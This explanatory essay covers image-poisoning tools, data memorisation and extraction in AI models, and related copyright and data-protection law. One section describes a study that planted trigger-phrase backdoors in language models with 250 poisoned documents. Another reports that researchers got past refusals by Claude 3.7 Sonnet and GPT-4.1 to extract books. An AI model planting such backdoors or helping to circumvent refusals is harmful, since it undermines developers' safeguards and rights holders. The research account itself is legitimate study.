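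In the experiments, Nightshade succeeded with about 2 poisoned pictures for every 100 clean pictures related to a concept. If that ratio holds for the whole of LAION-Aesthetic, poisoning "dragon" there would take about 12,500 pictures. Shan and colleagues report success with about 100, but most of their tests updated a finished model, such as Stable Diffusion XL, with 100,000 new pictures instead of training one from the start. If dragons are as common in such an update as in LAION-Aesthetic, it contains only about 100 related clean pictures, so 100 poisoned ones would match them in number. The result applies best to a developer that updates its model with small batches of fresh web data. The photographer would have a harder time with "portrait", since the word and related terms account for 3.28% of the dataset.

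With 50 poisoned pictures, between 70% and 80% of the images for the chosen concept were wrong, and with 200 more than 84% were. The damage also spread to related words, which means a developer can't avoid it by replacing "dog" with "puppy" in users' requests. This table gives the average share of wrong images from Stable Diffusion XL, by distance from the poisoned concept in the model's text features:

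| Distance from poisoned concept | Concepts at this distance | Wrong with 100 poisoned pictures | Wrong with 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 55% |
| More than 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 6% |

The last row shows no real damage, because unpoisoned models also got up to 8% of images wrong. Some effects spread further than these distances suggest. Poisoning "fantasy art" also made the model fail at paintings in the style of Michael Whelan, a fantasy artist, even when the prompt did not mention fantasy.

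When the researchers used 25,000 poisoned pictures to attack 250 concepts, 100 for each, the model's images became worse in general, including those for concepts nobody had attacked. If the update again had 100,000 clean pictures, a fifth of the new data was poisoned, far more than scattered artists could expect to achieve. The artists would also have to agree on which words to attack and what to turn them into, since one group turning dogs into cats and another turning them into cars would partly work against each other.

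### How far the protection survives

*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, by Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), is the most thorough independent test of tools against style imitation. It covered Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth with five historical and five contemporary artists. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 18 protected pictures per artist, with and without first trying to remove the protection. Online workers compared the resulting imitations with ones made from unprotected pictures, judging which looked better and which came closer to the artist's style. The protection worked if they almost never preferred the imitation from protected pictures, and had no effect if they preferred it half the time.

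The best of four removal methods reached a median rate above 40% against each tool. When a forger tried all four methods and kept the best picture, that picture did better than the imitation from unprotected work, though that imitation had only one attempt. Against Glaze, the rate was 30% even without removal, whereas the Glaze team's own evaluation implied at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues attribute the gap to small differences in the fine-tuning software. This matters more for artists than the removal methods do, because an imitator could defeat part of the protection by accident, just by using different software.

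Hönig and colleagues would have preferred artists as judges, but most of the artists they approached did not want to take part in a study that exposes weaknesses in the tools. Artists might notice differences that online workers miss. But most of an artist's customers are not artists, and the artist can lose work to an imitation that satisfies them.

Responding to another group's method, the Glaze team argued in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) that removal works poorly for artists whom the base model does not already know. The newer results contradict this, with the best method scoring 43.5% for contemporary artists and 42.2% for historical ones. Protection still varied widely between artists, and the tools gave them no way to check how well their own work was protected.

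In its reply, the Glaze team confirmed that the strongest method had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. It added that removing the protection often damages the picture too, especially faces and textured art. Smooth, flat colours are easier to clean. The team released version 2.1 with changes meant to resist this method. Hönig and colleagues acknowledge that the new version targets their methods, but object that it cannot protect pictures already online.

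Nightshade's protection can also be removed. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) trained software to recognise protected pictures. It identified 99.98% of Nightshade pictures without flagging any clean ones, and could then remove the perturbation. In the original Nightshade experiments, the best filters had found fewer than half of the poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones. The LightShed researchers also tested their software on Glaze and other tools.

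Shan and colleagues argued that if developers learned to detect Nightshade and discarded the altered pictures, the tool would still work as a "do-not-train" filter. LightShed undermines this fallback because developers can now clean the pictures and train on them. As with robots.txt, the developer decides whether to honour the photographer's refusal.

Foerster told the University of Cambridge that creators need to know they are still at risk, and called for better protection. The LightShed team shares its code only on request. But a developer with its own researchers could build something similar, since anyone can run the protection tools and study their output.

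Newer tools are designed so that their alterations are harder to remove. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, a 2025 paper, introduces one called AntiPure and tests it on photographs of faces. AntiPure scored 0.55 on a measure of how closely generated faces match the real person, compared with 0.59 and 0.61 for two older tools. Lower scores mean better protection. The gain is modest, and it doesn't show how AntiPure would perform against a method designed to defeat it.

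### Why the artist is at a disadvantage

The photographer has to choose her protection when she publishes. Someone who copies the portrait can keep it until a better removal method appears. She can replace the version on her site, but not the one on the copier's disk or in a web archive. The protection therefore has to withstand every removal method invented for as long as the picture is worth imitating.

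The Glaze team does not dispute this, and has warned since the first release that Glaze is not permanent. It disagrees with Hönig and colleagues about whether imperfect protection is worth having. The team compares Glaze to virus scanners and spam filters, which remain useful although attackers keep finding ways past them. The comparison holds only for new work, because updating a virus scanner makes an existing computer safer, while updating Glaze adds no protection to copies people have already made of a picture.

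How much this matters depends on how fast an artist's work changes. In the Glaze survey, over 40% of artists with work online expected their online collection to grow by at least 25% within a year. More than 81% said their style had changed during their careers, and half of those were less worried about their old styles being stolen. Such artists gain something from each update. But an imitator needs only about 20 pictures, so an established artist with a stable style and hundreds of unprotected works online gains very little.

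Hönig and colleagues also worry that artists will publish work they would otherwise have kept offline. The risk is real, because 53% of the surveyed artists who post online had reduced or removed their online work because of AI, or expected to, and exaggerated claims about a tool could change their minds. The argument is much weaker for pictures that artists have to show anyway to find customers. Using Glaze on those pictures takes some time and slightly lowers image quality, and it may stop imitators who don't bother to remove the protection. The photographer could sensibly use it on her public portfolio, but she should not put private pictures online because of it.

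### Text is harder to disguise

A perturbation can change every pixel of a portrait by an amount too small to see. Text consists of separate words and characters, so the smallest possible change replaces one of them, which readers may notice. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) gives this as the reason methods for images are hard to apply to text.

A few researchers have nonetheless tried to protect text this way. *ExpShield* (2024) is meant to let people alter their own web pages so that they are harder for language models to memorise. *TextCloak* (2026) rewrites text so that a model fine-tuned on it performs badly. In tests on science and medical exam questions, mixing in unaltered questions from similar collections hardly restored performance, and simple clean-up of the text also did little. A modified training procedure weakened the protection most.

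These results are encouraging for someone who owns a set of exam questions and fears that a company will fine-tune on it. They are less relevant to a novelist, who may not accept software that rewrites her sentences, and whose book would be a tiny part of the data in a large model's main training rather than part of a small fine-tuning collection.

### What 250 documents can do

A much-cited result on text seems more promising. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, each containing ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They aimed to make the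 models write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce nonsense.

This worked at every model size with 250 documents, but 100 were not enough. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training data. Before this study, researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to attack. Success also depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their percentage when the researchers fine-tuned finished models, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

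This seems to conflict with Nightshade, where the number of poisoned pictures had to grow with the number of clean ones. The likely reason is that Nightshade's pictures have to counteract millions of clean ones that teach a model what a dog looks like, whereas no clean text teaches a model how to continue a trigger phrase that nobody else uses.

For the same reason, writers can't use this result to keep a model from learning their work. Suppose a novelist hides a trigger and some gibberish on 250 pages of her website. If the attack works, the model produces nonsense when somebody types the trigger, which hardly anyone will, and behaves normally for everyone else. It still learns from the rest of her pages, and the attack itself depends on the model learning from the pages she altered.

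The effect may not last, either. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar trigger that made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their triggers survive the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot, and earlier studies of that question disagree. A developer can also filter out gibberish before training.

Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who invented a hot dog eating championship on a personal website and ranked himself first. Schneier says leading chatbots repeated the story within 24 hours. They almost certainly looked the page up when somebody asked, rather than learning the story in training as the title suggests, because training takes much longer. A false page can mislead a chatbot this way without changing any weights, and the effect can end when the page disappears.

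People have nevertheless organised campaigns to spread poisoned text. Some operators of decoy pages hope that the nonsense on them will also spoil training data. Poison Fountain, started in January 2026 by people describing themselves as AI industry insiders, asks website owners to link to corrupted material so that crawlers will collect it. It aims to damage AI models in general. Joining is a form of protest, because it does not make a site owner's own articles any harder to learn from.

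### Self-defence and harm to others

Ben Zhao, who leads the Chicago group, has compared Nightshade to "putting hot sauce in your lunch" to deter thieves at work, according to The Week's *Nightshade*. Many artists see nothing wrong with using it, because they alter only their own pictures, and a developer that respects refusals never trains on them. Critics liken the tool to illegal hacking, as Breen reports in *This Free Tool 'Poisons' AI Models*.

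The lunch comparison suits Glaze better than Nightshade. Glaze affects only a model fine-tuned on the protected work, so it harms the person who took the work. Nightshade is meant to change a base model for all its users, most of whom had no part in collecting the data. It could also affect a university that relies on the EU's research exception. The crude method's false captions would also mislead blind visitors who use screen readers. Nightshade avoids this by keeping captions accurate.

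An artist can answer that the developer chose to expose its users to this risk when it trained on unlicensed pictures, and that the developer can return to an earlier version of the model. This is a fair defence for an artist who poisons her own portfolio, but a poor one for people who upload poisoned files in bulk to other people's sites or target subjects unrelated to their own work. One of the simple attacks in the Nightshade study made a model draw Teslas when asked for sports cars, so a company could use the method to advertise its products.

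The law probably makes a similar distinction. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who transmit code or information and thereby intentionally damage a computer without authorisation. A photographer who posts an altered portrait on her own site, where a developer downloads it, is very different from the typical case. An organised effort to break a particular company's model is more similar, particularly if the participants announce that intention.

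Perturbations also add little to the artist's legal position. An altered image contains no statement refusing training, so the alteration is unlikely to count as a reservation under EU law, even if software can detect it. She would still need a line in robots.txt or a statement in the file's metadata. In the United States, removing Glaze is unlikely to count as circumventing an access control under section 1201, because anyone can open a glazed picture.

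While Glaze is an attempt at prevention, Nightshade's makers say in a statement quoted by MediaNama (2024) that their goal "is not to break models" but to make training on unlicensed data more expensive. They hope that developers will then prefer to buy licences. This will only work if checking and cleaning scraped pictures costs more than licensing them, or if developers fear damage that their checks would miss. LightShed makes both conditions less likely to hold for the tools it can recognise. Even if training on unlicensed data did become more expensive, artists as a group would benefit, including those who never used Nightshade, while each artist who uses it has to spend time applying it and accept lower image quality.

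## What a trained model retains of its training data

Once a developer has trained a model on the photographer's work, the photographer's remaining options depend on how much of that work the model has kept. Each item changes the weights slightly, usually in a diffuse way. A portrait helps a model learn how light falls on a face, and nobody could recover the portrait from that. But models also store some items almost word for word, and courts have begun to decide whether this makes the model itself a copy.

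### How much fits into the weights

A model has no room for all its training data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of language models and estimated, in *How much do language models memorize?*, that GPT-type models can hold about 3.6 bits per weight. Their largest model had 1.5 billion weights. If the estimate also holds for the largest version of Meta's Llama 1, its 65 billion weights can hold about 234 billion bits. Llama 1 learned from about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words), according to *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026), which leaves about 0.23 bits per token. Identifying one token in Llama 1's vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits without compression, and text can't be compressed enough to close that gap.

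A single work, however, takes up very little of that capacity. The first Harry Potter novel has a little over 100,000 tokens, or about 1.5 million bits without compression, which is less than a thousandth of one per cent of the total. The limit therefore means that a model can't be a copy of everything its developer fed into it, but an author can't determine from the limit whether the model contains her book.

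### Memorisation and extraction

In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper distinguishes memorisation from extraction, two terms that people often use interchangeably. A model has memorised a piece of training data if its weights hold that piece in some form, and extraction occurs when the model reproduces it in its output. Extraction requires memorisation, but a model may have memorised text that no known prompt will make it reproduce.

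The usual test for memorization takes 100 tokens from the training data, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50 (about 37 words). Much shorter matches are weak evidence, since two writers can easily produce the same five words in a row. The prompt also must not supply the text being tested for, because a chatbot will repeat a sentence on request whether or not it was in the training data.

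Language models usually choose each token at random from the likely ones, so the same prompt can produce the passage once and something else the next time. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore replaced the yes-or-no test with a probability. The chance that the model continues a passage exactly is the product of the chances it gives to each correct token, given everything before it:

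```
p = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × … × p₅₀
```

If the model gives every token in the passage the same chance, the results are as follows:

| Chance of each correct token | Chance of all 50 | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60.5% | 2 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 194 |
| 87.1% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 50% | 0.00000000000009% | about 10¹⁵ |

The product of the token probabilities is tiny unless the model gives almost every token a probability close to 1, which it doesn't do for prose that was not in its training data. Anyone who has the weights can calculate p without generating any text. Outsiders usually can't do this for a model kept on a company's own servers, so they have to collect outputs instead.

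Exact matching also misses trivial variations. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage that a model had no chance of continuing exactly, but an 86% chance of continuing with at most five tokens changed, added or left out.

### What raises memorisation

Repetition in the training data greatly increases memorisation. In a review of earlier research, *Merlin* (2026) reports that memorisation rises with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 100 adds about as much as going from one to 10. Removing exact duplicates cuts word-for-word memorisation about tenfold. Developers can therefore do a good deal to prevent memorisation, but software that looks for exact copies does not detect altered ones.

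Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, measured how much altered copies of a text contribute to a model's memorization of it. They inserted invented sequences of 100 tokens into books, ten times each, and fine-tuned a model on the books. A statistical test then told these sequences apart from similar ones the model had not seen, with a score of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was still 0.87 with four tokens changed in the copies, but only 0.59 with a single copy. A novel that fans quote on thousands of pages, with small mistakes, is thus much more likely to be memorized than a caption that appears on one photographer's website.

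Larger models memorise more. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained models of four sizes on the same data. The smallest completed 76,648 passages from that data word for word, and the largest, with about eight times as many weights, completed 175,813.

Shilov and colleagues note that earlier studies also linked memorisation to how unpredictable a sequence is. A model can predict a common phrase from its general knowledge of the language, but it has to store an unusual one to predict it. Still, the score of 0.59 suggests that even an unusual sequence leaves only a faint trace if it appears only once in the training data.

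### Books in open-weight models

The most detailed measurements concern books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time, calculated the probability p that the model would generate the 50 tokens at each position, and counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%.

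Most of the models had memorised hardly anything of most of the books. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights. This table shows what share of two novels lies in passages above each of three stricter thresholds. The developers of all three models used Books3.

| Model | Novel | p at least 1% | p at least 10% | p at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
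| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

A model can memorise some books far more than others, which an average doesn't show. Llama 3.1 70B has memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but nearly all of *1984*. Starting from the characters "Mr. and Mrs. D", it also generated an entire Harry Potter novel, with a similarity to the original of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is identical.

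To rule out coincidence, the researchers ran the same test on four books published after Meta had trained Llama 3.1. They found only copyright notices and popular quotations. Apart from such text, the likeliest of some 62,000 passages in one of these books had about a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of being generated by the model.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) turned this check into a rule that a passage counts as memorised only if its p is higher than comparable text from outside the training data would reach. The comparison matters most for short passages. On Wikipedia articles, OLMo 2 32B exactly completed 7.54% of ten-token passages from its training data, but the test allowed for 1.84% on articles from after training, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions could be false alarms. For 50-token passages, the figures were 0.74%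 and 0.04%.

For books, the researchers used a later book by the same author as the comparison. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B has memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the novel is almost certain to appear within 100,000 attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, extracting the least likely memorised passages would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Most of the memorised text is therefore unlikely ever to appear in anyone's chat.

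### Books in production models

Companies train their chatbots to refuse requests for long copyrighted texts, and some also filter the output. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether this is enough with four commercial models and 13 books in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly, while the researchers first had to overcome refusals by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the right order. These are the results for the first Harry Potter novel:

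| Model | Share recovered | Longest nearly exact passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its low figure reflects the refusal and may be a poor measure of what it has memorised. The table can't be used to rank the models either, because each row is one run with settings chosen for that model. Most of the other experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. Extraction failed at the first step for a novel from July 2025, which was too recent to be in any of the models' training data. Companies have since replaced these models, and the results don't carry over to the new ones. The results do show that a model's refusal to recite a book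 is no evidence that the book is missing from its weights.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuned commercial models reproduced up to 90% of some books. A. Feder Cooper objects that this figure counts matches as short as five words and that the prompts contained detailed summaries of the text the models were asked to produce.

### Completing a text after its removal

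Even a long exact match doesn't show which copy a model learned from. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues collected the 50-token passages that each of their models could complete when given the first half. They deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages. When they also deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the passages, the new models completed about 1%.

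They then searched the original data for a few randomly chosen surviving passages and found near-copies of all of them. Under the strictest filter, the surviving passages were increasingly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The 40% is probably far too high for a typical novel or news article. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the experiment on another model, notes that the memorised passages include many software licences and other standard texts, which appear on the web in many versions.

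The researchers also trained models to complete a text that never appeared in full in their training data. They took a recent social media post that the models could not have seen and fine-tuned the models on versions in which random tokens replaced about half of the original ones. Even a model with 0.5 billion weights learned to complete the original post exactly.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues reject the conclusion that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorisation. If the data contain a near-copy, they argue, the model has seen the content and can have memorised it. That explains what is in the weights, but somebody who has refused training also wants to know how it got there. If a newspaper blocks all AI crawlers and a chatbot recites one of its articles, the developer may have ignored the refusal or collected the article from a site that reposted it. The difference may not matter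 for a copyright claim, since a reposted article is still the newspaper's work, but it is decisive for proving that a crawler disobeyed robots.txt.

So an output is not sufficient evidence that a developer used a particular copy. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found that Microsoft's Phi 4 completes several passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, although Microsoft did not train it on whole copyrighted books. The passages are famous quotations, including one from the King James Bible. A lack of output doesn't show that a book was not used, either. *Sandman Slim* was in the training data of all three models in the table above, but they reproduce hardly any of it.

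### GEMA v. OpenAI

On 11 November 2025 a Munich court ruled on a case that GEMA, the German music rights society, had brought against OpenAI over nine song lyrics. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) explains that GEMA argued OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them word for word in answer to simple questions. The court essentially agreed, finding that the models behind ChatGPT 4 and 4o contain the lyrics in reproducible form and that this is a reproduction under copyright law, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. It ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany.

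Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the court based its reasoning partly on the probabilities of the tokens in the lyrics, which were "often close to 100%". OpenAI relied on the text and data mining exception, but the court answered that memorised lyrics remain in the finished model and are not used for further analysis.

The measurements support this reasoning for the nine lyrics. When a model assigns a probability near 1 to every token, the whole passage also has a high probability, which does not happen with unfamiliar prose. When a six-token prompt yields a 300-page novel, the novel's wording can only have come from the weights, despite AI companies' objection that weights are only numbers and contain no text.

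The same measurements show that memorisation varies so much between works that the ruling on nine lyrics proves little about others. It is also unclear whether a model contains a text in "reproducible" form if generating that text would take longer than the age of the universe. Most of the memorised part of *The Da Vinci Code* could not be extracted in any realistic number of attempts, so a court that applied the "reproducible" test strictly might exclude that part.

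OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to MME (2026), and Hogan Lovells lists the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court.

### Getty Images v. Stability AI

A week before the Munich decision, the High Court in London ruled on Stable Diffusion. Getty Images had already dropped its claim about training, leaving a claim of secondary infringement, which includes importing an "infringing copy" into the United Kingdom. Getty argued that the weights were such a copy because making them in the UK would have infringed its copyright. According to Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects of Gen AI*, Getty did not argue that the model is or includes a copy of any of its pictures, but claimed that the law doesn't require it to be or include one.

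Justice Joanna Smith disagreed and held that an infringing copy must be a copy. She wrote that training on Getty's pictures had changed the weights, but that "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025).

The judge's finding would be wrong as a statement about AI models in general. Llama 3.1 70B stores a novel, and Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues cite studies in which image generators reproduced pictures from their training data. But the judge ruled on the evidence before her, and Getty had not tried to prove that Stable Diffusion had memorised any particular photograph. Managing IP's *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI* accordingly interprets the ruling as covering models trained abroad that do not store the work in their weights. A photographer who could prove that a model had memorised her portrait might still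 win in London. The two courts disagree less than the headlines suggested, because GEMA, unlike Getty, offered evidence of memorisation.

In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", which no British court had considered before. According to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, if Getty's interpretation prevails, the weights of a model trained overseas could be an infringing copy even when the model has memorised nothing, because training without permission would be enough. Taylor Wessing (2026) adds that this interpretation would presumably affect only the downloadable version of the model, since the web version runs on servers outside the UK and nobody imports its weights.

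### Whether a refusal can reach the model

If the weights contain a work, its owner can make demands about the model itself. On the Munich court's view, she can do so even if she didn't reserve her rights in time. Even if the text and data mining exception covers training, as Advocate General Szpunar thinks, it may not cover a copy that stays in the finished model. If the weights contain no copy, a refusal after training can affect only the stored dataset, later models and any outputs that resemble her work.

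The answer also determines what a developer has to do. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* lists output filters, licences and retraining later versions as possible responses. A filter hides the lyrics from users but leaves them in the weights, so it would not satisfy an order to stop storing them. Without a licence, OpenAI would have to remove the lyrics from the model, replace the model, or run it outside Germany.

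The consequences could be much larger for models with public weights, because every download would pass on another copy. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues conservatively assume a million downloads of Llama 3.1 70B, each of which could count as distributing *Harry Potter* unless fair use protects it. American courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, but they have so far been unreceptive to the argument that a model is itself a derivative of its training books.

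The photographer would gain little even from the Munich view. She would have to show that the model has memorised her portrait, and a picture that appears once among billions probably isn't memorised. Creators of famous, widely copied works are in the best position to make such a claim. The sitter, named in the caption, has no copyright to rely on and would instead have to ask whether the weights contain personal data.

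## Withdrawing consent under data protection law

The portrait and the name in its caption are the sitter's personal data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A company that collects them for training needs a legal basis, and the sitter can in many cases demand that it stop using or erase them. These rights clearly cover the stored picture. Whether they also cover a model trained on it depends on what the model's weights contain, which regulators disagree about.

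### Consent, objection and erasure

Article 7 requires a developer that relies on consent to prove that the sitter agreed. The sitter can withdraw at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing. However, a withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful. (Processing is the GDPR's term for any use of personal data, including storage.) If the sitter agreed in 2025 and withdrew in 2026, model training done between those dates remains lawful, but Article 17 requires the developer to erase the stored portrait unless it has another legal basis for keeping it. If the model's weights also contain the sitter's data, storing them after the withdrawal is further processing, which the consent no longer covers.

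Most people in scraped pictures never gave an AI developer any consent to withdraw. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, published its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*. The EDPB says consent is most probably not available as a legal basis, because a scraper has no contact with the people concerned. It adds that the absence of a robots.txt file does not amount to consent. An agreement between a photographer and the person pictured does not extend to an AI company either.

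Developers usually rely on "legitimate interest" instead. The developer must have a lawful interest, such as building a chatbot, and must need the data for it. The sitter's interests must also not outweigh the developer's. When regulators weigh the two, they consider what the sitter could reasonably expect. The EDPB gives the example of a platform that uses robots.txt and CAPTCHAs against scrapers and tells users that it forbids AI development with their data. People who post there cannot reasonably expect a company to scrape their data for that purpose. The photographer's robots.txt file could therefore help the sitter, though the draft gives it more weight if the sitter knows about it.

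If a developer relies on legitimate interest, the sitter's main right is to object under Article 21 for reasons connected with their own situation, such as hiding from a violent former partner. The developer must then stop using the data unless it can demonstrate compelling grounds that override the sitter's interests. Article 17 also entitles the sitter to erasure if the objection succeeds or if the developer had no valid legal basis. There are exceptions to Article 17, including for freedom of expression and for research that erasure would seriously impair.

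All of this assumes that the developer can find the sitter in its data. The developer does not have to gather extra information to identify people who might exercise their rights. If it cannot identify the sitter, the rights of access and erasure apply only if the sitter supplies something that identifies them, such as the portrait's web address. A developer may also publish a general notice if informing everyone individually would take disproportionate effort, so the sitter may never learn that the developer has the picture. The EDPB recommends a searchable list of scraped web addresses, which would help a great deal, but only as good practice.

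### Whether the weights contain personal data

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper by Hamburg's data protection authority, argues that language models do not store personal data. Before training, software splits a name such as "Mia Müller" into fragments like "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller" and replaces them with numbers. The model then learns how the fragments tend to follow one another. In the authority's view, a high probability of "ller" after "Mü" reflects a pattern in German and contains no information about a particular Mia Müller. The authority contrasts this with an exam answer, which points to one person, and a vehicle identification number, which points to one person's car.

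The authority acknowledges that researchers have extracted personal information from models, but argues that these attacks take expertise and that checking the results requires access to the training data. Under EU case law, ways of identifying people do not count if they are illegal or disproportionately laborious, and the authority thinks these attacks may be both.

Hamburg's argument from fragments is weak. A database also stores a name as characters that mean nothing individually. The important question is whether somebody can recover the name, and researchers have recovered nearly whole novels from language models. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), also contradicts Hamburg, stating that language models can reproduce personal information verbatim from their training data. But Hamburg may well be right in practice about a person whose name appeared only once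 in the training data.

According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous depends on the model. For every person in the data, there must be only an "insignificant" likelihood that somebody could extract their data directly from the model, or that the model would reveal it in answer to a query, whether or not the user intended this. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, so they may demand tougher tests for weights that anyone can download than for a model that only employees can reach. A model fine-tuned to imitate one person's voice can never be anonymous, because it exists to reproduce that person's data.

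Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026), the same data can be anonymous for one holder and personal for another. A company that runs a model might be unable to identify the sitter, while the developer could by comparing outputs with captions it has stored. Data can also stop being anonymous when extraction techniques improve. A licence that forbids users to extract personal data would not be enough to make public weights anonymous, because the Board does not treat a contractual ban as a legal prohibition. If anonymisation fails for one person, the holder must treat the whole dataset as containing personal data unless it can handle the parts separately, which is hard with weights.

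The draft also describes a way of testing whether something a person infers from data really comes from a particular individual's record. In the notation of the guidelines, D is the original data, D′ is a copy without that individual's records, and A is the process that turns data into the version under test. For an AI model, A would be training:

```
A(D)   the model trained on all the data
A(D′)  the same model trained without the sitter's data
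```

If both models guess from the sitter's surname that the sitter is Polish, the guess comes from what they learned about other people and does not show that A(D) contains the sitter's data. But if only A(D) gives the sitter's correct date of birth, the information came from the sitter's records. The test is sound, but it is very expensive for a large model. To find out whether it must remove the sitter's data, the developer would have to train a new model without that data, which would settle the matter anyway by replacing the old one. The Board also allows a developer to trace how the inference arises or, when neither method is possible, to show that general knowledge would have been enough to make it.

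On the Hamburg view, the sitter can have the portrait deleted from the dataset and can make demands about a chatbot's output, but has no claim against the model. The model may stay in use even if the training was illegal. On the Board's view, the right to erasure can extend to the weights of a model that fails the anonymity test. If the model passes, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the sitter has much the same rights as on the Hamburg view. But the Board insists that developers demonstrate anonymity rather than just assert it.

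### Objection forms and account settings

Meta started training AI on public posts by adult users in the EU on 27 May 2025, relying on legitimate interest. It had postponed the plan in 2024 after noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation, filed complaints in eleven countries and the Irish regulator intervened. Meta's 2025 objection form let users object without giving a reason, which is more than Article 21 requires. But Meta warned that it might still use an objector's picture or name if someone else posted it. The sitter's objection may therefore not keep the portrait out of the training data if the photographer posts it on Instagram.

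A German consumer association asked the Cologne Higher Regional Court to stop Meta from training AI on users' posts. The court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before training began. It made a preliminary finding that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective alternative, and that users could avoid the training by objecting or making their posts private. The opt-out therefore helped justify training on the posts of everyone who did not use it. The court ruled in an urgent procedure without a full hearing of the evidence, so the decision is weak authority for other companies, particularly those that scrape data from people who have no account with them and never receive a notice.

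People who use chatbots have a simpler control, because the provider knows which conversations are theirs. In 2025 ChatGPT had a setting called "Improve the model for everyone", and OpenAI said that switching it off kept new conversations out of training. Anthropic introduced a similar setting for Claude's consumer users that August. It said that switching the setting off would keep their chats out of future training, but that the data would remain in training already under way and in finished models. Switching off ChatGPT's setting doesn't remove anything from existing weights either.

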